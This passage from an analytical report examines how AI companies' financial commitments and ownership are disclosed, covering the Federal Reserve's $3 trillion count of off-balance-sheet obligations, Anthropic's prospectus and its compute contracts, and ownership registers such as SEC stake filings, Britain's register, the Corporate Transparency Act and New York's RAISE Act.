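A tenant's residual value guarantee gets similar treatment. The tenant records only the amount it will probably have to pay, and Meta has recorded nothing for Louisiana because it does not consider payment probable. Even if that forecast is reasonable, it can leave out a lot of risk. A 30% chance of paying $20 billion has an expected cost of $6 billion, but the recorded liability would be zero because payment is less likely than not. The rules are stricter for a company that guarantees somebody else's obligations. It normally has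 to record the estimated fair value of the guarantee at the start, although this may be a small fraction of the maximum payment.

### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

On 13 November 2026 the Federal Reserve published its twice-yearly Financial Stability Report, with a new section called "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, none of the five previous editions had such a section. The Fed's staff looked at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, and found that they had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. The staff also found a combined total of more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer has to pay for a minimum amount even if it does not take delivery, and residual value guarantees.

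The seven companies' ordinary debt is much smaller. Barr expected it to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026, while EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts it above that level by mid-year.

The Fed published totals without a breakdown by company. Cape Fear Advisors tried to rebuild the totals from each company's filing for the period ending nearest 30 June 2026, the date of the Fed's chart.

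| Obligation | Fed's published figure | Cape Fear's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | Over $1 trillion | $1.14 trillion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | Over $2 trillion, together with guarantees | $1.93 trillion |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | Part of the figure above | $0.115 trillion |
| Total | Over $3 trillion | $3.18 trillion |

Guarantees, the part most likely to surprise a shareholder, are only about 4% of the reconstructed total. Alphabet has guaranteed $51.4 billion, Broadcom $29 billion and Meta $28 billion. Most of the rest is the companies' own rent and orders. Microsoft has $329.1 billion of leases that have yet to begin, and Nvidia has promised its suppliers $279 billion. Alphabet has $707 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content. Content is hardly AI infrastructure, so if the Fed's staff counted those contracts in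 the same way, their total includes commitments for other things. Cape Fear could not establish exactly what the staff put in the second group, and its own figures differ slightly from those it read off the Fed's chart.

The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) calls the $3 trillion "off-balance-sheet debt" and adds it to the $800 billion. The Fed warned against this, describing the figures as undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. The Fed's total counts a payment due in 2040 in full, whereas a balance sheet records a lease at its present value. In the example above, the same rent would be $15 billion in the Fed's total and $9.7 billion on the balance sheet. Barr also said the difference complicates comparisons, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'*.

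Discounting would not make the two figures equivalent, because a borrower has already received the money it owes, while a company with a supply contract will get chips or electricity in return for its payments. Guarantees may never cost anything. Barr called the total a "potential maximum nominal value", and a sum of maximums can include losses that are unlikely to happen together. It can also count related promises twice. If Alphabet commits to buy chips from Broadcom, and Broadcom commits to buy the parts, both contracts could count towards the total even though they pay for the same chips.

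Yet the total leaves out OpenAI, the neoclouds and the private developers' own rents and debts, because they are not among the seven companies. For example, it includes neither OpenAI's rent at SB Energy's Ohio campus nor the developer's construction costs there. It also leaves out Nvidia's guarantee for that project, of up to $105 billion, which dates from August 2026, seven weeks after the date of the Fed's chart. Nvidia would have to pay if the tenant became insolvent or failed to make up a missed payment, and the maximum falls over 20 years. Adding the full $105 billion to Cape Fear's reconstruction would nearly double the guarantees, to $220 billion.

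According to Protos, the European Central Bank (ECB) arrived at a larger total a few days after the Fed, counting $4.5 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies (the Fed's seven plus Anthropic). That was 287% more than in 2025, which implies an earlier figure of about $1.2 trillion. The two central banks may not have counted the same kinds of contract, so the difference between their totals is not a reliable measure of Anthropic's commitments.

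The Fed's main concern was how these promises connect strong companies to weak ones. A developer with poor credit can borrow cheaply if Microsoft has signed a lease for the building, and the Fed said the arrangement works "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the stronger companies. In a downturn, the large companies might absorb losses that would otherwise spread through the financial system, and their shareholders would bear those losses. The Fed added that the large companies' exposure "may be substantially larger than suggested by their on-balance-sheet liabilities".

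The largest US bank holding companies are also exposed, by close to $1 trillion according to the Fed. That includes lending to the big technology companies and to developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and electricity companies involved in AI. A loan to Microsoft is much safer than one to a developer with a single half-built site, so the total alone does not show how much banks might lose. It also shouldn't be added to the $3 trillion, because a bank's loan to a developer and the lease that secures it would both be counted, though they concern one building. The Fed examines large banks' exposures in its annual stress test, and its report described the banking system as sound.

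### Hidden, or not yet due?

In an earlier and narrower count, Moody's put the undiscounted data centre lease commitments of the five largest US hyperscalers at $969 billion at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun. The other $307 billion was for leases that had begun and so should already have been on the balance sheets.

The Moody's figure of $662 billion is comparable with the Fed's $1 trillion for leases, not its $3 trillion, because Moody's left out supply contracts and guarantees. The Fed's lease figure is still higher because it includes Broadcom and Nvidia and runs to the middle of 2026, after six months in which the companies signed more leases. Moody's also calculated that the $662 billion equalled 113% of the five companies' adjusted debt. That ratio compares undiscounted rent with debt, a comparison the Fed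 later warned about, so it is better read as a sign of scale than as a forecast of debt growth.

Moody's has argued that these liabilities are not yet due rather than hidden. The accounting rules support this view. As each building opens, its lease moves from the notes to the balance sheet at present value, so the companies' reported liabilities will rise for several years even if they sign no new leases. Investors can anticipate this rise by reading the notes. Cape Fear's reconstruction is also good evidence for Moody's view, since an outsider using seven public filings got close to the central bank's total.

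The argument is much weaker for individual projects. Notes to the accounts usually give one figure for all the leases that have not begun, without naming each landlord and site or the lenders who will depend on the rent. A reader can learn that Microsoft has promised $329.1 billion, but not which developers would fail if Microsoft gave up its options to extend. This is a serious gap for anyone measuring concentration, because two developers that look independent may rely on the same tenant.

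### Customers funded by their suppliers

Equity investments also connect these companies. Barr said hyperscalers and makers of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) had invested over $100 billion in AI laboratories and cloud start-ups, which use the money to rent or buy computing from their investors. He called this circular financing.

Suppose a chip maker invests $1 billion in a neocloud, which spends all of it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $1 billion of revenue and holds shares in the neocloud, but it has received no money from anyone else. The chips are real, so a researcher who estimates the number of chips from revenue, as Epoch AI does, would still count them correctly. But the sale is much weaker evidence that people want to pay for AI than a sale paid for with outside money. The ECB also noted in its *Financial Stability Review*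 (2026) that circular financing makes it hard to gauge underlying demand.

Barr noted that the investments are small for the companies that make them but critical for the start-ups that receive them. The start-ups will eventually have to replace the money with revenue from customers. He also counted collateral guarantees, such as those behind leased chips, as indirect circular financing, because a supplier uses its own credit to help a customer buy from it.

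Even full compliance with the accounting rules may not reveal circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from it. The supplier can report its stake in one note and its sales in another, often combined with other investments and customers. A private start-up reports neither the investment nor the purchases. To work out how much of the supplier's revenue began as its own money, an analyst needs both the investment agreement and the purchase contract, with dates. Barr was nonetheless "less concerned about direct losses" because relatively little debt supports the boom so far, and more worried that investors who had borrowed to buy shares might all have to sell at once.

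### Duties attached to asset-backed bonds

Some data centre debt reaches investors through securitisation. A sponsor puts income-producing assets, such as leases or loans, into a special-purpose vehicle, which sells bonds and repays them from the income. SEC staff addressed data centre securitisations in a letter dated 29 July 2026. In such letters, staff explain how they interpret the law. A staff letter lacks the force of a rule adopted by the commissioners, but issuers and their lawyers generally follow it.

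The legal category of these bonds matters because US law attaches extra duties to an "asset-backed security", even one sold privately. The term covers bonds secured on financial assets that pay themselves off over time, such as loans and leases, if investors depend mainly on the income from those assets. The sponsor normally has to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. It must also report publicly when investors demand that it buy back assets that were not as described. If the bonds have a credit rating, the findings of any outside firm hired to check the assets generally must be published. A separate rule bars those who put the deal together from betting against it. None of these duties apply to a bond outside the definition, though the laws against fraud still do.

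There is a reasonable case for treating data centres differently. Congress introduced most of these duties after the 2008 financial crisis, in response to lenders selling on huge pools of mortgages without caring whether the borrowers could pay. A data centre bond may depend on a few buildings with one well-known tenant, which a professional investor can examine directly. The sponsor also often keeps the ownership stake, which takes losses before the bonds do. Requiring it to hold a further stake in a prescribed form could raise the cost of building without making anyone more careful.

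Having only a few tenants makes a deal easier to understand but also concentrates the risk. Pools with different names and sponsors could all depend on the same few technology companies, and would then lose value together. A sponsor's ownership stake is a safeguard only if the sponsor can't sell it or borrow against it soon after the deal, and the retention rule restricts both. The public filings are thin and would not have revealed the lease terms, but privately sold bonds leave so few public documents that losing even these would make the market harder to follow. The case for relief is strongest for a single building whose sponsor will stay invested, and weakest for a mixed pool that a sponsor assembles and sells.

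### Who holds the risk

The Fed could add up the seven companies' promises because listed companies have to publish them. The investors who hold the debt are harder to trace. Lichtenberg reports that the riskier parts are held by high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend mostly to smaller firms) and other private debt vehicles. These are only types of investor, so a reader cannot tell which funds and insurers hold the risk or how much each has.

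By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt connected to advanced computing that year, about five times as much as in all of 2023. The Fed estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of such debt was outstanding in public markets, but said that private credit deals make the total harder to measure. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) quotes the Fed as saying that the links between builders, lenders and special-purpose vehicles "create vulnerabilities that necessitate close monitoring".

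Some of that information is public. Mutual funds and business development companies publish their investments, and US insurers list their bonds in filings with state regulators. An analyst searching those lists for exposure to Meta would have to know that Beignet Investor and Sopaipilla Investor depend on rent from Meta, because neither name mentions the company. Private funds don't publish such lists, although many report some information confidentially to regulators.

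Each extra layer between the building and the investor makes the link between them harder to trace. A bank may lend to a private credit fund that lends to a developer, and it may not know every data centre the fund finances. Barr warned that this kind of opacity can make a sell-off worse, "as it is hard to know where risk resides". A life insurer could own Hyperion bonds directly and also through a fund. PIMCO manages money for other people, so knowing that it was the main buyer does not identify who would bear the loss.

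## What Anthropic's prospectus revealed

Until Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, outsiders had to estimate who owned the company and how much it had promised its suppliers. Anyone could then compare those estimates with the company's own figures.

The public share sale closed on 20 November, when Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or rent out computing capacity, bought another $26 billion of stock privately, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

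### Before and after the filing

Some early estimates of investors' stakes in Anthropic came from the investors' accounts. When a start-up raises money at a higher valuation, a shareholder that marks up its stake reports a gain. Dividing that gain by the rise in the start-up's value gives a rough estimate of the shareholder's stake. Amazon reported a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic for the third quarter of 2025, and Aigazine reported estimates based on such figures of 7.8% for Amazon and 8.8% for Google. The Amazon estimate implies that Anthropic's value had risen by about $122 billion.

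By June 2026, Fortune was reporting estimates of Amazon's stake in Anthropic in the "mid-to-high teens", alongside the 14% for Google from court papers. The compute deals that Anthropic and its suppliers had announced came to about $180 billion. Reuters then saw a confidential draft of the S-1 and reported that long-term commitments had passed $417 billion by early 2026 (*Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, Business Standard, 2026).

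| | Before 26 October | S-1 of 26 October | November amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's stake | 7.8% (2025 accounts); mid-to-high teens (June 2026) | About 9%, plus notes convertible into about 11% more (Bloomberg's calculation) | 14.7% after the listing; 23.8% if every note converted |
| Google's stake | 8.8% (2025 accounts); about 14% (court papers) | At least 6.6% (Bloomberg's calculation) | 13.7% after the listing |
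| Compute and infrastructure commitments | About $180 billion announced; over $417 billion in the leaked draft | Large contracts listed, but no total | $895.4 billion, later $900.9 billion |
| Revenue through cloud partners | 47% in 2025 (leaked draft) | 48% in the first half of 2026 | – |

Bloomberg calculated the October percentages for Amazon and Google from the filing, in a story Hindustan Times ran as *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Bloomberg's figure for Google leaves out an early $300 million investment, which the Financial Times had reported but Anthropic did not detail in the S-1. Anthropic gave its own percentages on 17 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. In the final prospectus, Amazon's and Google's percentages fell slightly to 14.6% and 13.4%, after Anthropic raised both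 the price and the number of new shares.

### How far off the estimates were

Much of the apparent rise in Amazon's stake, from 9% to 14.7% in three weeks, comes from a difference in definition. Bloomberg's 9% is fully diluted, meaning that it also counts shares that do not exist yet, such as those that noteholders could claim, and its figures imply a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Anthropic's 14.7% counts only the stock in existence after the listing, about 13 billion shares. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares would be about 11% of the larger total. The rest of the increase is real, because Amazon gained nearly 300 million shares by converting some of its notes.

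Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic, although their agreement limits it to 12%. Amazon may waive the limit but "has elected not to", so the 12% is presumably calculated from a larger share count than the 14.7%.

The June estimate for Amazon was therefore reasonable, slightly above what Amazon ended up owning and well below the 23.8% it could own by converting everything. Outsiders could not have been much more precise without knowing the conversion terms. In October Amazon held about $6.2 billion of notes. At the price of Anthropic's previous funding round, $58.90 a share adjusted for a later stock split, that sum would have bought about 105 million shares. But the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). They could be converted into 1.84 billion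 shares, more than 17 times as many.

The court papers on Google were slightly out of date. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so the new shares made up 6.7% of the company. An investor that owned 14% beforehand and bought none of them would have dropped to about 13.1%. Google's stake just before the listing was about 12.6%, according to Asianet Newsable, and it rose again because Google took part in the private sale.

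Bloomberg's estimate of "at least" 6.6%, which it calculated with access to the S-1, was much further off. It corresponds to about 1.1 billion shares, but Google had about 1.8 billion after the listing. Google's option to buy $10 billion of stock in the private sale accounts for only 120 million shares of the difference. The missing $300 million investment may account for much of the rest, since early investors paid so little per share.

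The estimates from the 2025 accounts were probably too low even when they were made. Alphabet does not name Anthropic in its accounts, so analysts had to guess how much of its gain came from Anthropic. Amazon does name it, but revalues its notes every quarter and its preferred stock only when someone else pays a new price, so one quarter's gain may reflect only part of the investment.

The public figure for Anthropic's computing commitments, $180 billion, was less than a quarter of the real total. It was a sum of what companies had chosen to announce, not an estimate of the total. The total was also growing fast. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable computing commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it had signed contracts worth $895.4 billion by 2 November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic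 Share Price* gives the latest total before the listing as $900.9 billion.

### The contracts

Anthropic's largest contracts, as it described them in the S-1, were these:

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Computing power |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Runs to 2033; due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
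| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Runs to 2036; due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |

A week later Anthropic raised the Google figure to $121.3 billion. The five then add up to about $558 billion, counting SpaceXAI at its maximum. If the $895.4 billion total includes all of them in full, they make up 62% of it, and Anthropic owes the remaining sum of roughly $337 billion under other contracts. More than $70 billion of the commitments is due within 12 months, according to BusinessToday. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects it may pay under arrangements with no fixed amount.

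The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models. A customer can buy Claude through an existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft account, and the cloud company collects the money, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Only 11% of Anthropic's revenue came this way in 2023. Anthropic warned investors that these companies can see its prices and might favour their own models. The FTC had already studied the companies' partnerships with AI developers.

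The S-1 came with 33 exhibits, many of them contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Anthropic can pay rent on its chips by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. Before the filing, an outsider who knew that Broadcom supplied Anthropic's chips would not have known that Broadcom was also lending Anthropic the rent.

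### One company's filing, another's contract

Some of Anthropic's contracts became public while its draft S-1 was still confidential. SpaceX, whose subsidiary SpaceXAI rents computing power to Anthropic, listed in June 2026 and named Anthropic in its prospectus. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which reconstructed Anthropic's finances from public sources that same month, used this competitor's S-1 as its source for what was then Anthropic's largest known contract. A contract becomes public if either party has to report it.

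Whether a company has to report a contract usually depends on materiality. Under the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Materiality therefore depends on the company's size, since a contract worth $1.7 billion a year would transform a small cloud company but would make little difference to Alphabet.

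*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with everything its partners had filed with the SEC in 2026, and found 18 relationships between Anthropic and a supplier, investor or host. Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four cases. In eight, only Anthropic named the partner, and in four, only the partner named Anthropic. Neither named the other in the remaining two, one of which was Anthropic's relationship with CoreWeave, though CoreWeave had mentioned it in press releases and a presentation to investors.

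A contract can be material to only one of its parties. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, a cloud company. The average annual amount equals 39% of Akamai's yearly revenue, and Akamai told its shareholders that the agreement was "no longer immaterial". The agreement is about 1.3% of Anthropic's total commitments, and Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai. Google's contract with Anthropic is worth ten times as much per year but equals only about 4% of Alphabet's revenue, and Alphabet refers to Anthropic as "a private company".

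Cape Fear compared seven suppliers. The four for which Anthropic's business equalled at least 39% of revenue all named Anthropic somewhere, while Alphabet and Microsoft, at 4% and 2%, did not. Amazon named Anthropic even though the contract equals only 1.5% of its revenue, perhaps because its investment in Anthropic is so large. Seven companies are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits a test based on materiality. As a result, the public learns most about the smaller suppliers and least about the hyperscalers, which matter more for concentration.

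A company that names its partner in one document may leave the name out of later ones. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is worth 63% of its revenue, but SpaceX's quarterly report calls the customer "Customer B". Broadcom named Anthropic in an April filing but wrote "our customer" in its quarterly report. Researchers can match these labels to Anthropic for now because they have the earlier documents. Matching them will get harder if SpaceX changes its labels or gains another customer of that size.

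When both companies report an investment, outsiders can compare their figures. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued its debt on the same notes at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal, because a company takes its own credit into account when valuing its debt. But a gap of $15.7 billion on a single investment is a reason to be careful with any estimate of ownership based on one company's gains.

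### What a company may leave out

A company is legally liable for material errors in its S-1, so the figures there deserve more trust than those in a press release, though the company can still legally omit a lot.

Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts. SEC rules allow this for terms that are not material and that the company treats as private or confidential. Since 2019 a company has not needed permission in advance, although the SEC's staff can ask for the full text. Rijo lists some of what Anthropic withheld:

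- the price of each pod of chips (a large group of linked machines)
- the revenue targets that Anthropic must meet to get some of Google's money
- the amounts of computing capacity that unlock some of Amazon's
- several prices at which notes convert into shares

Researchers need these numbers, though a shareholder may be able to judge Anthropic without them and publishing them could weaken the company's position with other suppliers. With the price of a pod, researchers could estimate how many chips $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases covers, much as Epoch AI does with Nvidia's revenue. The conversion prices would help them work out who might own Anthropic in future. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company can still draw up to $77 billion in convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. That sum would convert into about 930 million shares at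 $83 each, and twice as many at half that price.

US accounting standards require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, and how much, but not who the customer is. In the draft that Reuters saw, two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Selling Claude does not make the cloud companies customers under this rule, because Anthropic treats the person who buys Claude through Amazon as its own customer. An outsider who relied on the 10% rule alone could miss that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through three companies.

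Many shareholders also go unnamed. The standard table of large shareholders lists directors, executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting stock. Anthropic has about 7.5 billion voting Class A shares, so an investor could own about $31 billion of them at the listing price without appearing in the table. According to press reports, the investment firm ICONIQ Capital has about $17 billion of Anthropic stock and Menlo Ventures more than $14 billion. Asianet Newsable notes that Anthropic did not individually name holders below 5% unless they were selling shares in the offering.

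Non-voting stock is a bigger gap. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares, which make up about 43% of the company, as "primarily strategic business partners". Amazon holds 33.9% of the class and Google 31.6%. The other holders have the remaining 34.5%, or about 15% of Anthropic, which is slightly more than Amazon's stake. The public does not know how much each of them holds.

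Cape Fear pointed out that the 10 November version of the prospectus left Amazon and Google out of the shareholder table because their shares carry no votes. Anthropic published the two companies' percentages a week later. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether SEC staff had asked for these figures, because the SEC waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before releasing its correspondence with the company. The 5% reporting threshold for investors in listed companies also ignores non-voting shares, so Amazon will not normally have to report converting more notes into Class N shares.

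### Companies outside the rules

Most of this became public only because Anthropic wanted to sell shares to the public. A private company in the United States does not have to publish accounts, however large it is. The main exception is for companies with many shareholders. A company with more than $10 million in assets must register with the SEC and start reporting once a class of its shares is held by 2,000 people, or by 500 who are not accredited investors (accredited investors are, roughly, those who meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise).

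Large private companies can usually stay below these numbers. The count leaves out employees who received their shares as pay and includes only holders named on the company's register. A fund that invests for hundreds of people normally counts as one holder, unless the company knows the fund exists mainly to avoid the rule. The test therefore has little to do with how much the public might need to know. A company with a few very rich backers could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute without reaching them.

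Even a company that has decided to list can keep its figures private for months. It need not publish its S-1 until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June and did not publish an S-1 until nearly five months later. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* found that the table of contractual obligations was blank in that draft, in five confidential amendments and in the public filing. Anthropic completed the table on 2 November, 16 days before the registration took effect. Outside estimates were furthest from the truth on compute, and the blank table meant that this gap lasted almost until the listing.

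OpenAI remains private. It had also planned to list in 2026, but the Financial Times has reported a delay to the first half of 2027, according to AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had postponed the listing to deal with safety concerns. The Financial Times also reported that weak demand had forced OpenAI to cut a private funding round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion.

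Without a prospectus, outsiders can be wrong even about OpenAI's revenue. In September 2026 the press widely reported that the company's annualised revenue was $70 billion. In October Axios reported that this figure was $20 billion too high (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Its sources said someone had adjusted the number upwards to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

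A developer that sells access to its model through a cloud company can count revenue in two ways, and both are legitimate if readers know which one it uses. If a customer pays the cloud company $100 and the cloud company keeps $16, the developer can report $100 of revenue and a $16 cost, or just $84 of revenue. Anthropic uses the first method, and OpenAI had complained to investors that this inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Reuters could measure the effect for 2025 from Anthropic's draft prospectus. The cloud companies kept about $351 million, so the second method would have cut Anthropic's revenue by about 8%, from $4.58 billion to about $4.23 billion. OpenAI has published no accounts that would allow the same calculation, and Axios had to rely on people willing to talk.

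## Registers of company owners

OpenAI can keep its finances private until it lists on a stock exchange, but some laws require companies or their shareholders to report who owns the company even when nobody is selling shares. The reports go into a standing record called an ownership register.

How much a register reveals depends on who must file, how large a stake must be before it counts, who checks the filings, and what a late or false one costs. Four registers cover AI companies, or once looked as if they might:

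| Register | Who files | Reporting threshold | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stake filings (Schedules 13D and 13G) | The investor | More than 5% of a class of voting shares in a listed company | The SEC, after publication | Varies; $10,000 to $750,000 in one group of cases |
| UK register of people with significant control | The company | More than 25% of shares or votes, or certain kinds of control | Companies House, which now checks identities | A fine or up to two years in prison |
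| US Corporate Transparency Act, as passed in 2021 | The company, unless exempt | 25%, or substantial control | No routine check | For wilful violations, up to $500 a day and two years in prison |
| New York's RAISE Act, section 1428 | Large AI developers | 5% if private, 50% if listed | A new state office | $1,000 a day, possibly more |

### Stakes above 5% in listed companies

Congress introduced the US stake filings in 1968, after a wave of takeovers in which buyers quietly built up large holdings. An investor that acquires more than 5% of a class of voting shares must tell the SEC, which publishes the filing. Schedule 13D, the full form, covers the investor's identity, the source of its money and its plans for the company. Investors that do not seek control can usually file the shorter Schedule 13G.

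For decades an investor had 10 days to file a Schedule 13D, and could keep buying in the meantime from shareholders who did not know about the stake. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) cut this to five business days, and gave investors two business days to report any material change. Large institutions such as fund managers normally have until 45 days after the end of the quarter in which they pass 5%. Previously they could wait until after the end of the year.

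Many investors missed even the old deadline. SEC staff counted 1,161 first-time Schedule 13D filings in 2022 and estimated that 29% were late. Only about 29% would have met the new deadline. Among filings from 2011 to 2021, the staff found that about 11% were late when the investor had built up its stake by trading, compared with 34% when the shares appeared to come from a merger, a listing, a private sale or some other event outside the market. Big investors in AI developers mostly get their shares through such events.

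The SEC does not verify a filing before publishing it, and it pursues late filers in batches. *SEC Enforcement Sweep Picks up Multiple Companies and Insiders with Late Filings* (Posner, 2024) describes 23 cases that the agency announced together in September 2024, a year after a similar group. The penalties were small for anyone who can afford 5% of a large technology company. Individuals paid between $10,000 and $200,000 and companies between $40,000 and $750,000, according to the National Law Review.

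Investors who held their shares before a company listed get the longer deadline too. Someone who already owned more than 5% of Anthropic's voting Class A shares when it listed in November 2026 has until 16 February 2027 to file, because the 45th day after the end of the quarter is a Sunday and the next day is a public holiday. Amazon and Google do not have to file, because their shares carry no votes.

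Some investors have a large financial interest in a company without owning its shares. Under a cash-settled derivative, a bank pays the investor whatever the investor would have gained on the shares, and the investor pays the bank for any loss. The SEC proposed treating certain holders of these contracts as owners, but dropped the idea in the final rule and instead issued guidance on when existing law might already cover them. Outside those circumstances, an investor could have as much at stake as a 6% shareholder and never appear in a filing.

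### Britain's public register

In 2016 the United Kingdom opened a register of the people who own or control its private companies, and anyone can search it for free. A company must name everyone who has more than 25% of its shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its board, or has "significant influence or control" in some other way. The register gives the size of each holding only in bands, such as 25% to 50%.

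At first the registrar, Companies House, had to accept almost any completed form. The campaign group Global Witness analysed the data in 2018 and found more than 10,000 companies that had named a foreign company as their owner, which the rules generally do not allow. The register listed about 4,000 owners under the age of two. Over 335,000 companies reported that nobody met the test. Some of those reports were presumably true, since a company with five equal shareholders has no owner above 25%, but Companies House could not tell which.

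The authorities rarely punished false filings. In 2018 they won their first conviction for false information on the company register. The man convicted had registered companies in politicians' names to show that nobody checked the filings.

Global Witness could find these errors because the register was public. It also found evidence that disclosure had changed behaviour. Money launderers had often used Scottish limited partnerships, a type of firm that did not have to name its owners until 2017. By the end of that year, new registrations were about 80% below their peak.

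Parliament gave Companies House stronger powers in 2023, and since March 2024 it has been able to question and reject information. Identity checks were voluntary from April 2025 and became compulsory for new directors and owners that November, with the requirement extending to existing ones over the following year. These checks should remove infants and borrowed names from the register. But they establish only that people are who they claim to be, so a nominee with a valid passport can pass while holding the shares for someone else.

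The 25% threshold is also too high to capture most investors in AI. Amazon and Google each own less than 15% of Anthropic, so their shareholdings alone would not put either company in a register like Britain's.

### The US register that lost its companies

Most American states do not ask who owns a company when they register it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to collect that information nationwide. Companies would report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, which would keep the names in a closed database. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements*, the original proposal to implement the act, lists the aims as preventing money laundering, terrorist financing, tax fraud and other crimes.

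Criminals tend to use small companies with no real business, so the act exempted from filing 23 kinds of company that seemed less suspicious or that already reported to a regulator. One exemption, the law firm BCLP notes, covered large operating companies, defined as those with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in US sales and an office in the country. OpenAI and Anthropic easily qualified, so the act would never have produced a list of their owners.

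It might have given officials some information about data centres. A financing vehicle such as Beignet Investor, which borrowed the money for Meta's Hyperion campus, is unlikely to have 20 employees, so unless another exemption applied, it would have had to name the people who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. Its bondholders would not have counted as owners.

Companies began filing ownership reports under the US Corporate Transparency Act in January 2024, but opponents challenged the act in court and judges suspended it more than once. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to file, and they did not have to name American owners. The exemption removed over 99% of the more than 32 million companies the Treasury had expected to report.

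The change also shrank a register in New York. A state that borrows federal definitions can lose most of its data when a federal agency changes them. Cogency Global's *New York’s LLC Transparency Act Part II* explains that New York had used the federal definitions in its own law for limited liability companies (LLCs), a common legal form for investment vehicles. By the time the law took effect in January 2026, it covered only foreign LLCs, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, even those do not have to name American owners.

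Some members of Congress want to repeal the Corporate Transparency Act, and they continued their attempt in 2026 with the Repealing Big Brother Overreach Act. Repeal would have little immediate effect, since so few companies still have to file. But a future Treasury could then no longer require American companies to file again by issuing a new rule, and Congress would have to pass a new act.

### New York's list of AI developers' owners

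New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is mainly about safety plans and incident reports, but section 1428 also requires large developers to disclose who owns them. California's similar law has no such requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. From 1 January 2027, a "large frontier developer" may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports.

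A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A developer of such a model is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Its headquarters can be anywhere, as long as someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York.

Public.Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* reproduces the ownership rule in full. If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer or did so in the previous five years. If either is publicly traded, the statement need only name those with 50% or more.

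The act does not define "beneficially own" or specify whether an "interest" of 5% means a share of the votes or of the company's value. The two often differ at AI companies.

OpenAI will probably still be private on 1 January, so it will have to name its 5% holders. When it reorganised in October 2025, it said its non-profit foundation held 26% and Microsoft about 27%. SoftBank reported a stake of about 11% at the end of that year. Later funding rounds have diluted these stakes, but all three should still be well above 5%.

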